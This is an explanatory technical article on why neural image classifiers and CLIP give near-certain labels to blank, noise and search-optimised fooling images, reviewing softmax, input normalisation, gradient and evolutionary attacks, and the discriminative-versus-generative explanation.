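# Confident classification of blank and noise images by neural networks

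## How an image classifier gives a confidence, and what counts as an empty image

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "great white shark" or "lion". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and many learn from ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks do well on ordinary photographs, but they can also give a label with near certainty to a picture in which no person would see an object, such as a field of static or a canvas that is almost entirely one colour. Researchers call such pictures fooling images or rubbish class examples, and they disagree about why networks label them so confidently.

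In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) began with an all-black canvas and changed one randomly chosen pixel value at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the score of a class picked in advance. The network was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. After the search had changed 3.62% of the pixels, the network gave the chosen class a confidence of 99.61%, the median over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how the network calculates confidence and exactly what image it received.

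### From pixels to a confidence

A colour picture reaches a classifier as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. According to the documentation of *vit_b_16*, the version of ViT-B/16 in the common software library PyTorch, the software resizes the picture, cuts out the central 224 by 224 pixels, rescales every value to lie between 0 and 1, and then normalises each colour channel by subtracting one fixed number and dividing by another. The network therefore receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

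Those numbers, written together as x, pass through many layers of arithmetic whose weights come from training. The second-last stage yields a list of features, h(x). The last layer forms one weighted sum of the features for each class, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, a study of how classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures, write as

o = Wᵀh(x) + b

The entries of o are the logits, one raw score per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no natural scale. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

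pᵢ = exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives "lion" a logit of 12 and every other class a logit of 0. The exponential of 12 is about 162,755 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the probability of "lion" is 162,755 / (162,755 + 999), or about 99.4%. Confidence rises steeply over a few units of logit, from 13% at a lion logit of 5 to 52% at 7 and 89% at 9.

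The confidence depends only on the differences between logits. If every logit drops by 100, a common factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, and the confidence stays at 99.4%. The confidence therefore shows that one class scored 12 above the rest, but not whether the scores as a whole were high or low. The probabilities also sum to one for every input, and the ImageNet list has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier divides the full 100% among sharks, lions and the other classes even when the picture is blank. The most even split possible is 0.1% for each class.

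Softmax confidence also differs from measured accuracy, although on photographs a higher score tends to go with a correct label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, on 50,000 photographs it had not been trained on. Its median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% when the top label was correct and 33.7% when it was wrong. The same paper reports fooling images with 99.99% confidence, well above the median for correctly labeled photographs.

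### Three cases that are easy to run together

"The network is confident about an empty image" can describe three findings, depending on the input. The input may be a blank image, in which every pixel has the same value. It may be a noise image, whose pixel values are drawn at random and not changed afterward. Or it may be an image that began as blank or noise and that a search then altered to raise the score of a chosen class. All three are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model trained on, but a classifier can behave well on one and badly on another.

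Bitterwolf and colleagues set a confidence cut-off that 95% of genuine ImageNet photographs passed, then counted how many synthetic images also passed. For a vision transformer and two ConvNeXt networks (a convolutional design, which scans the picture with small filters), none of the black, white, grey or other single-colour images passed. A rejected image could still have scored far above the 0.1% it would get if confidence were spread evenly across all classes, because the cut-off can be low. For one vision transformer in the paper, it was 38%. Still, plain black did not get the near-certain label that the altered canvas got in *SPOOF*. The vision transformers in the two papers were trained differently, so this is not a controlled comparison. The results don't conflict, because Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the response to a black image, while Gupta and colleagues measured what a search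 with up to 50,000 trial changes can reach from one.

A classifier that doesn't confidently label random noise may still confidently label optimised noise. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class more than 50% confidence on pure noise. They trained a network that made no such errors and was no less accurate on clean pictures, but it was again vulnerable to false labels when they adjusted the noise by a single calculated step.

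For this reason, *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports results on random noise and on fooling images separately. Detectors that rely on classification probability mostly classify the fooling images as familiar, with high confidence. This is nearly unavoidable, because the images' creators selected them for a classification probability of 99.9% or more.

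The reverse inference also fails. A successful search from a black canvas shows that the search can reach a high-confidence image from there, but it does not show how the network labels the black canvas itself or unmodified noise. This matters in practice because a covered lens or a faulty camera can produce a plain black frame by accident, whereas an optimised image normally exists because someone searched for it.

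### "Blank" is not one input

Black, white and grey rectangles look equally empty to a person, but after normalisation they are very different inputs. For ViT-B/16, PyTorch subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue channels and divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These constants are means and standard deviations computed from ImageNet photographs, and PyTorch has generally prescribed them for its pretrained ImageNet models. The calculations for four plain images are as follows.

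| Plain image | Red, green, blue before normalisation | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0, 0, 0 | −2.12, −2.04, −1.80 |
| ImageNet mean grey | 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Exact mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.07, 0.20, 0.42 |
| White | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.43, 2.64 |

Normalisation turns the mean grey, which is slightly warm, into the zero vector. The network's first layer multiplies these zeros by its weights and outputs only its built-in constants, so a plain grey image is about as close to "no input" as such a network can get. A black image is a strong input by comparison, because its 150,528 numbers are all around −2, at one extreme corner of the range that a picture can occupy. White lies at the opposite corner. Many convolutional networks also pad the edges of the normalised picture with zeros, which in effect puts a thin frame of mean grey around a black image and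 so gives it edges.

The choice of colour can change a result completely. ViM, one of the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, uses the network's features as well as its logits. With a vision transformer and the same 95% rule, it accepted none of the black images, 46% of the grey ones and all of the white ones, so a test using only black images would have made it look reliable.

In the opening example, Gupta and colleagues call their starting canvas black and write it as x = 0, but they do not state whether those zeros are values before or after normalisation. The network received roughly −2 everywhere if they are values before normalisation, and the mean grey if they are values after it. The search draws new pixel values between 0 and 1, the range before normalisation, so the zeros seem more likely to be values before normalisation too.

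Definitions of noise also vary. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* uses two kinds. In the first, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The second draws values from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clips them to the same range. The mean and variance imply that about 62% of the clipped values are exactly 0 or 1, so the second kind has much harsher contrast. Goodfellow and colleagues drew their noise from a bell curve centred on zero, where half of all values are negative. An error rate on "random noise" therefore applies only to the kind of noise and the normalisation used in that test.

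### Gradient ascent on the input

Training adjusts a network's weights so that its scores fit the labels of the training pictures. Gradient ascent on the input keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Nguyen and colleagues used this method.

1. Pick a target class t and a starting image. They started from the ImageNet mean, with random noise whose standard deviation was 1/255 of the brightness range, about one step of an ordinary 8-bit image.
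2. Run the image through the network and read off p(t|x), the softmax probability of the target class.
3. Compute the gradient of that probability with respect to the image. This is a list as long as the image itself, with one number per pixel and channel, and each number gives the rate at which the probability would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves in training, delivers the whole list in one backward pass.
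4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + α∇ₓp(t|x), where α sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat from the second step until the confidence reaches the desired level, here 99.99%.

Differentiating the softmax formula shows what each step can exploit:

∇pₜ = pₜ (∇oₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇oⱼ)

The first term in the brackets points towards pixel changes that raise the target's logit. The second subtracts the average of these directions over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A step can therefore increase the target's probability by raising its logit, lowering the logits of other classes, or both. The procedure does not favour images that a person could recognise. The result also depends on the starting noise, and Nguyen and colleagues got visibly different images for the same class from different random starts.

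A single gradient step is sometimes enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a chosen class. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew random noise, added a multiple of the gradient for a chosen class, and counted a success when the network gave that class at least 50% confidence. Averaged over the ten classes, 75.3% of attempts succeeded. "Airplane" was the hardest class, at 24.7%. But the network had never labeled unadjusted noise "airplane", so the labels it gives random noise are a poor guide to which labels one step can produce.

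Gradient ascent needs access to the network's weights, but the search in *SPOOF* needs only the output probabilities. It tries random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. Evolutionary algorithms, which mutate a population of images and keep the highest-scoring ones, also need only the outputs. All of these methods produce optimised images in the sense used above.

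### Fooling images and adversarial examples

The same gradient can also turn a photograph of one thing into what a classifier labels as another. An adversarial example starts from a picture with a correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation, a pixel-by-pixel change small enough that a person would still give the original label, and the classifier gives a different one. Goodfellow and colleagues compute such a perturbation in one step,

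η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the training cost for the correct label. The sign function moves every value by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the cost. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that "adversarial" has no precise definition, though the usual one requires an example to be close to a real data point under some measure of distance. They add that fooling images are far from all training data by any reasonable measure, whether it compares pixels or appearance. The two therefore call for different remedies. An adversarial example has a correct class that the classifier should have kept to, whereas a fooling image belongs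 to none of the available classes, so the best a softmax classifier can do is spread its probability nearly evenly.

The size of the perturbation does not determine whether an image counts as empty. The canvas in *SPOOF* differs from plain black in under 4% of its pixels, but it still counts as empty because plain black has no correct label. Gupta and colleagues also set no limit on how much a pixel could change, since there was no recognisable content to preserve.

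### Discriminative and generative models

Three probabilities come up repeatedly in the dispute over fooling images. In each, x is an image and y a label.

The first, p(y|x), is the probability of a label given an image, such as the probability of "lion" for a particular image. For any one image, the probabilities sum to one over the labels. Softmax outputs these probabilities, and a model that learns only p(y|x) is a discriminative model.

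Reversing the order gives p(x|y), the probability of an image given a label. For the label "lion", this is how likely a particular image is among pictures of lions. The label is fixed, and the values sum to one over all possible images.

Finally, p(x) is the probability that the source of the training photographs produces this image, whatever its label. If pixel values are continuous, p(x) and p(x|y) are densities, and the sums over images become integrals.

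The joint probability p(x,y), of getting this image together with this label, connects them:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

where p(y) is the overall share of the class. A generative model is a model of p(x), p(x|y) or p(x,y). As Nguyen and colleagues point out, someone who has the complete joint distribution can compute both p(y|x) and p(x) from it, whereas a discriminative model supplies only p(y|x). Many generative models can also produce new images by sampling from the distribution they have learned. Some can do that without being able to state the probability of a picture that a user hands them.

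## What happens when networks are given blank and noise images

Research on fooling images began when Nguyen and colleagues used an automated search to alter images in ways that raised a network's confidence. They write that they had hoped people would recognise the results too. They used AlexNet, which mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs, and LeNet, a much smaller network trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, which mislabels 0.94% of digits.

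### Evolving images for AlexNet and LeNet

The search used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, to evolve images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. The algorithm keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At every step it picks a random image from the archive, mutates it and runs the result through the network. If the new image scores higher for any class than the archived one, it replaces that image. The best "goldfish" can therefore become the ancestor of the best "lemon".

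Nguyen and colleagues ran this search with two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that the algorithm can mutate it. The direct encoding stored three integers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each of 256 × 256 pixels, a total of 196,608, and set them to random values, so the search started from a noise image and optimised it. Each number initially had a one in ten chance of mutating, and that rate halved every 1,000 generations. An average mutation therefore altered nearly 20,000 numbers at the start but fewer than one after generation 15,000, so the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run can have improved the image very little.

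The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the vertical coordinate through a sine function makes the picture repeat from top to bottom, and passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function gives it left-right symmetry. The search mutates the small network, so one mutation can recolour the whole image in a regular way. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable objects on Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose which images survive. AlexNet's top label for those objects was often related to the name the breeder had chosen, so the encoding could produce pictures that both people and networks recognise.

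Within 200 generations on MNIST, both encodings produced unrecognisable images that the network classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. The direct images look like static. The CPPN images have more structure. Images for "1" tend to contain vertical bars, and images for "2" tend to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

ImageNet was harder for the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had images that scored 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, close to the 86.7% that AlexNet gave photographs it labelled correctly. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops, including mirrored ones, so an image had to do well at more than one alignment to score this high.

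The two medians describe different kinds of image. People cannot name an object in the CPPN images, but these are bold, regular patterns, not blank images or noise. The often-repeated finding that a network labels television static as an animal with near certainty is based on the directly encoded images, which reached that level of confidence in fewer than one class in twenty in this experiment.

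Gradient ascent from near the ImageNet mean reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet and produced a third kind of image, again mostly unrecognisable. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on extreme pixel values, the images became somewhat more recognisable and the confidence fell slightly. AlexNet therefore gave high confidence to some images close to a plain canvas, although the direct search had not found any. This suggests that the 21.59% from the direct search reflects a weak search as well as any resistance the network had.

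### Do the images work on a second network?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether CPPN images evolved on one network depend on that network's accidental quirks, in which case they should fail on another. They showed the images to a second network with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% if their labels were unrelated. The two MNIST networks agreed on 46.0%, compared with about 10% for unrelated labels.

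High confidence carried over between networks less often than the label did. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images. Among the ImageNet images with matching labels, 96.6% got a higher confidence score from the network that had guided their evolution. The images thus contain something that both networks respond to, but they are also tuned to one of them.

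Agreement was even lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images against three networks at once, scoring each image by the networks' average confidence. This made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations the median confidence was still 65.2%, and 231 classes had images at 90% or more.

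### SPOOF and a larger search budget

Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary searches in December 2025 and extended them to ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16. With the original settings, their AlexNet medians were 25.89% for the direct encoding and 90.81% for CPPNs, close to the first results. They then increased the population from 400 to 1,000 images and allowed 50,000 trials per class, up from about 8,000 for the direct encoding and 2,000 for CPPNs.

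| Median confidence | Direct, original settings | Direct, 50,000 trials | CPPN, original settings | CPPN, 50,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% |

The AlexNet row shows that the 2014 figure was low because the first search stopped too early. Optimised noise could reach near certainty in most classes. A modest confidence from any search of this kind is only a lower bound on the highest confidence the network would give an image.

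SPOOF, their own search method, starts from a black image and works without the population and the archive. Each trial changes one colour channel of one pixel, and each class again gets 50,000 trials. On ViT-B/16, the median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 trials.

| SPOOF from a black canvas | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes counted as successes | Median share of pixels changed |
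|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

With the same number of trials, SPOOF got a much higher median score from ResNet-50 than either evolutionary search did. ResNet-50 looks fairly resistant in the first table but hardly resistant at all in the second, which is a second reason to treat these scores as depending on both the network and the search method.

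Gupta and colleagues rely mainly on medians, which don't show how badly the search did on the weaker classes. AlexNet's median is 96.85%, so half of its classes must lie between that and 100%. Since its overall mean is 75.42%, the other half must have averaged only about 51% to 54%. The same calculation gives about 59% to 61% for the weaker half of ResNet-50's classes. For ViT-B/16, even the weaker half averaged about 99%.

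The success column also needs careful reading, because the preprint does not state how confident the network must be for an image to count as a success. On ResNet-50, the direct search with the original settings succeeded in 81.34% of classes even though its median confidence was 28.67%, so success presumably means that the network ranked the chosen class first, even with low confidence.

Some statements in the preprint contradict its numbers. Gupta and colleagues write that SPOOF changes under 3% of pixels on average, which is true of the three networks together but not of ViT-B/16. They also describe ResNet-50 as strongly resistant when SPOOF starts from a black canvas, but its median there is 98.02%. They may have meant the random starting image, for which they make the same claim elsewhere.

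The newest classifier Gupta and colleagues tested is ViT-B/16, a 2020 design that they call arguably the current state of the art. It was the easiest of the three to fool with static and with sparse dots, even though it is newer and more accurate on photographs. But one transformer is not enough to establish a trend, and they tested no later classifier. They also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images, which delayed SPOOF but did not stop it.

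### Whether the starting image matters

SPOOF also works from other starting images, but more slowly. Gupta and colleagues report high confidence from a white canvas after a modest delay, and the poorest results from a canvas of random pixels. They show these comparisons only as curves, without giving final values. Random pixels plausibly give the poorest results because one changed pixel stands out on an even canvas but is hard to distinguish among 50,000 others that already differ from each other.

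The starting image makes almost no difference to an attacker who can compute gradients. In *Fooling Examples*, Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023) started with all-black images, all-white images and two kinds of random noise. They limited how far any pixel value could change, usually to 32 steps, which is an eighth of the brightness range on an ordinary 8-bit scale, so a black image stays dark. They targeted 1,000 labels on four ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG16. Nearly every attempt succeeded, whatever the starting image. Gupta and colleagues overlook this paper when they call the 2014 work the only other fooling attack at ImageNet scale.

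Other laboratories routinely use optimised noise in experiments. For *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), researchers drew every pixel independently at random, then used the gradient to adjust the pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a target class more than 99% confidence. They showed the resulting images to 200 people.

The starting image matters again when the finished image is tested on a network that wasn't used to make it. Zhang and colleagues optimised images on three of their networks at once and tested them on the fourth. Images that began as black got the intended label 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 8.2% for images that began as uniform noise, in which every value is equally likely. Perhaps the test network responds only to the faint pattern when the background is black, but also responds to the background when it is strong static. The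 experiment does not isolate this effect, and images that began as noise drawn from a bell curve transferred better than those that began as uniform noise.

Zhang and colleagues also sent images to Google's Cloud Vision service, a commercial system whose weights they could not see. The service recognised the target in 63.4% of the images that started black, 51.2% of those that started white and 0.2% of those that started as evenly distributed noise. It labelled one image made from a black canvas "Hammer" with a score of 0.81. The scoring was generous, because the service returns up to ten labels and they counted a success if any of them was close in meaning to the target. For an image aimed at "shark", they give "animal" as an example of a close label. Even so, the results for images that started black or white show that almost empty images can fool a deployed system without access to its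 internals.

### Sparse fooling images

SPOOF's images are mostly black, but 1.25% of a 224 by 224 image is still about 630 pixels. Five years earlier, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) had asked how few pixels are enough to fool a network in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* They define a sparse fooling image as a single-colour image with at most k altered pixels, and made most of theirs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 by 32 pixels.

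The search uses differential evolution, which keeps 500 candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. It makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the new one if the target class scores higher. This repeats up to 3,000 times.

For VGG16, an older convolutional network, changing five pixels on a black canvas was enough to raise average confidence to 99% for each of the ten classes. In some cases one pixel was enough. For example, a plain black image scored 0% for "bird", but changing a single well-chosen pixel out of 1,024 raised the score to 99% on average over 50 images. Other combinations of canvas colour and class failed completely. On a blue canvas, VGG16's confidence in "car" stayed at 0% even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues suspected that their search method was at fault, and results from a second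 method support this. The second method used gradients to find a sparse image whose internal features resembled those of a photograph of a car. It produced blue images that VGG16 labelled "car", though without a fixed limit on the number of altered pixels.

On ImageNet, Kumano and colleagues had much less success. With five pixels and a shorter search, almost all their images failed against ResNet-50, and results for the dog and cat classes were among the worst. Nguyen and colleagues had also had trouble with these classes when using CPPN images, and considered two reasons for it. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs and cats, so a network may have learned them more thoroughly. It also has separate classes for many breeds, so features that raise the score for one spaniel breed raise the scores for others too, and softmax then divides the confidence among them.

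A much longer search found a grey canvas with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues do not mention this result when they write that the method failed on ImageNet. With 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, the search could require about 30 million evaluations of the network to make one image, compared with 50,000 for SPOOF, which alters more pixels.

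Kumano and colleagues also proved that such images must exist for some simple models, and the linear case shows why a handful of pixels can be enough. Take a classifier with two classes whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. Let δᵢ be the weight of pixel i for the target class minus its weight for the other class, and let R be the greatest brightness. On a black canvas the best choice is to set the k pixels with the largest positive δᵢ to R. The target then reaches a confidence of at least M exactly when

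ln(M / (1 − M)) ≤ R Σ δᵢ

where the sum runs over those k pixels. The left side is the lead in logits that softmax needs, and it grows slowly: 2.2 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.99%. The right side gains a new term with every altered pixel. With R = 255, the weight differences of the chosen pixels need to add up to only about 0.009 for a confidence of 90%.

Kumano and colleagues derive similar conditions for a network with one hidden layer and for a kernel method (a classifier that compares the input with stored examples). They argue from these results that more complex models are more vulnerable. This is an extrapolation, because the faster growth they derive for those models assumes that the relevant weights are all positive, which is not generally true of deep networks.

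Kumano and colleagues took the features from VGG16's second-last layer for 500 photographs and 500 sparse fooling images (the altered canvases) and projected them onto two dimensions. The fooling images for "plane" landed near the photographs of planes, and the other classes behaved similarly. A two-dimensional projection cannot show that the features match overall, but it is evidence against the idea that a fooling image gets its label from a remote region of feature space that no photograph reaches.

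They attribute much of the problem to max pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small patch and so discards its exact position. In their tests on MNIST, a small network with max pooling gave 99% confidence or more to nearly every combination of digit and background, while the same network without it often could not be fooled on grey and white backgrounds. Max pooling cannot be the general explanation, because ViT-B/16 has none and was the easiest network for SPOOF to fool. They also tested a capsule network, which is designed to preserve the arrangement of parts. Its confidence on the sparse images stayed near or below 20%, but its average confidence on real digits was also 20%, so the low score is poor evidence of resistance.

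### Plain blank images

The same tables also give each network's confidence on the single-colour image before the search altered it. An even split over CIFAR-10's ten classes would be 10% each. The table gives the top class for each colour.

| Plain image | VGG16 | Network in Network | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | cat, 62% | cat, 33% | deer, 65% |
| Grey | ship, 81% | ship, 36% | ship, 81% |
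| White | ship, 84% | bird, 35% | plane, 71% |
| Red | plane, 97% | cat, 28% | cat, 62% |
| Green | cat, 50% | deer, 30% | plane, 99% |
| Blue | plane, 95% | ship, 50% | plane, 65% |

A network can therefore be nearly certain about an empty image without any search for pixels to change. Three of the eighteen results are at 95% or above with no perturbation. Some sparse fooling images get most of their score from the blank image they start from. For example, VGG16 gave "plane" 97% for a plain red image, and changing pixels raised that only to 99%.

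An association between planes and blue sky, learned from real photographs, may partly explain why blue images were classified as planes. But VGG16 was slightly more confident of a plane when the image was red, and ResNet-50 was most confident when it was green. The third network, Network in Network, is also convolutional. Its confidence never exceeded 50%, although it was the most accurate of the three on real photographs, at 84% against 80% for the other two. The response to a plain colour seems to vary a good deal from one network to the next.

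These are small networks with ten classes and modest accuracy, and their scores do not apply to ImageNet models. No comparable softmax scores have turned up for plain images on a 1,000-class ImageNet network, though they may well exist. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's test placed plain images below a cut-off but did not give their individual scores.

SPOOF's averaged curves cannot show how confidently a network classifies a blank image, even though each search starts from a plain black one. The starting image is the same for all 1,000 target classes, and the network's probabilities for those classes sum to one. The mean starting confidence is therefore 0.1% whether the network spreads its confidence evenly or puts nearly all of it on one class.

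### Image-text models

The networks so far choose from a fixed list of classes. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, can compare an image with any text. It turns the image x into one list of numbers, g(x), and the caption c into another, f(c), and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, c) = g(x) · f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

A perfect match between an image and a caption would score 1, but in practice even a fitting caption scores only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, reasoned that an image unlike any photograph might match a caption more closely than real pictures do, and perhaps match many captions at once. They started with a random image and used gradients to raise its lowest score over a set of captions, so that no caption's score stayed far below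 the others.

For ten captions naming famous paintings and their artists, the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33, while a single unrecognisable image scored 0.54 or 0.55 for all ten. In an image search for any of those titles, it would rank above the painting. A second image, optimised for 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the test photographs of those classes. In the other 975 classes, it outscored 87.3% of photographs on average. Freiberger and colleagues found similar weaknesses in BLIP and SigLIP, two later image-text models, but they started those tests from an ordinary photograph, so the results are not evidence about noise.

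High scores of this kind do not imply high softmax confidence. This image scores almost equally on all ten titles, so a softmax over them would not assign near certainty to any one. It scores higher than other images for a given caption, whereas a fooling image for AlexNet scores higher for one label than for the other labels.

Freiberger and colleagues link the weakness to the modality gap, the tendency of CLIP's image and text vectors to occupy separate regions. After they shifted the two groups closer together, the image for 25 classes outscored only 3.2% of photographs. An image optimised against the shifted model still outscored 63.2%, so the shift weakened the attack but did not remove the vulnerability.

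The comparison also included an unoptimised noise image. CLIP matched it to the caption "Random noise image" with a score of 0.28, about as high as a painting scores for its own title. It scored no more than 0.18 for any of the paintings. The image optimised from noise scored 0.24 for the noise caption, less than half its score for the *Mona Lisa*.

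## The view that classifiers learn what separates classes, not what the classes look like

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that their results come from the difference between discriminative and generative models. A classifier trained to model p(y|x) only has to find boundaries between classes. Any pattern that is common in one class and rare in the others helps with that, whether or not the pattern looks like the object. An image that contains only the pattern can then score as high as a complete example.

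Some of their CPPN images fit this description. The "baseball" is white with red stitches, the "remote control" shows rows of buttons, and the "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue. People would not name the objects unprompted, but they can often see the connection once they know the label.

The argument also has a geometric version. A classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, and photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. The region labelled "lion" can be far larger than the part that lion photographs occupy, so an image can lie deep inside it without resembling a lion.

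### Why the rarity of an image does not affect its label

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label as

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class, a, is compared with another, b:

p(a|x) / p(b|x) = p(x|a) p(a) / [p(x|b) p(b)]

If one image is a billion times less probable than another under every class, p(x|y) and p(x) are both smaller by that factor, so the two images get identical label probabilities p(y|x). Softmax likewise depends only on the differences between logits. A logit can equal the logarithm of p(x|y)p(y) plus any amount that depends on the image but not on the class, and training on labels does not determine that amount.

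The usual training cost, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p(y|x) over the training pictures. The logarithm of the joint probability splits into two parts:

ln p(x,y) = ln p(y|x) + ln p(x)

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the classes for a given picture. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without estimating how likely the picture is to occur.

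### A correct posterior where there are no data

A case with one number per input shows how far this can go. Let two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the left class centred on −1 and the right class on 1. The log odds in favour of the right class are

ln [p(x|right) / p(x|left)] = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

| x | Log odds | Probability of the right class | Density p(x) |
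|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 0.027 |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The most typical member of the right-hand class, at x = 1, gets a probability of only 88.1%. A value of 10 gets a probability of nearly 100%, although only about one draw in 2 × 10¹⁹ would be 10 or more. AlexNet was likewise more confident about the gradient-ascent images than about a typical photograph it labelled correctly.

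The calculation is correct, since a value of 10 that came from one of these two classes would almost certainly have come from the predicted one. But the probability is valid only if x came from one of them, and a faulty instrument or a deliberate search can produce a 10 that came from neither. Even a perfect p(y|x) can therefore give one class a high probability where no data occur.

Changing to a generative model does not alter the posterior. Linear discriminant analysis, the simplest generative classifier used in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), fits a bell curve to each class, with the same spread for both, and compares the two densities. Here it would also give log odds of 2x. For generative models to resist fooling, as Nguyen and colleagues predict they may, the system must also check p(x) and lower its confidence when p(x) is very low.

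The example depends on the two classes having equal spreads. If the left class had a standard deviation of 2, the log odds at x = 10 would be about −24.7, and the correct posterior would put nearly all its probability on the left class. Data near the centre can reveal the spread of each class, but the answer at 10 follows only from assuming that the bell shape holds that far out. The cancellation of p(x) explains why training permits high confidence on images that never occur. It doesn't predict that a given network will have it, because a classifier that gave 50% at x = 10 would have practically the same training loss.

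### When one cue is enough

Training also does little to teach a network a second cue once the first one works. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is p(y|x) − 1, where p(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to that class. Its size is 0.5 when that probability is 50% but only 0.01 when it is 99%, so an image that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence hardly changes the weights.

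Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They added one pixel to the left border of each MNIST training image, at a position that indicated the digit's class. A residual network made no errors on these training images. When they removed the pixel at test time, the network mislabelled 73.8% of the images, compared with 90% for guessing. It had learned something about the digits, but far less than an ordinary MNIST network does.

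The same paper explains the argument in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Once the pixel's position has revealed the class, the digit's shape can't reduce the uncertainty further, so cross-entropy training is finished, even though the shape alone would also have identified the class.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its final values to an image. Its error rate was 29.5%, similar to a standard ResNet-18's. They combined the 1,000 logits from one photograph with all the other final values from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152. The logits therefore leave out most of what a person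 would use to tell the classes apart, as one would expect if training stops once the network finds features that separate them.

### Removing repeated elements from fooling images

Many of the CPPN images made by Nguyen and colleagues repeat one pattern many times. This could be a side effect of the encoding, which tends to produce regular images, or the repetition could itself raise the network's confidence. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many images the confidence fell, though only slightly, so the extra copies had raised it.

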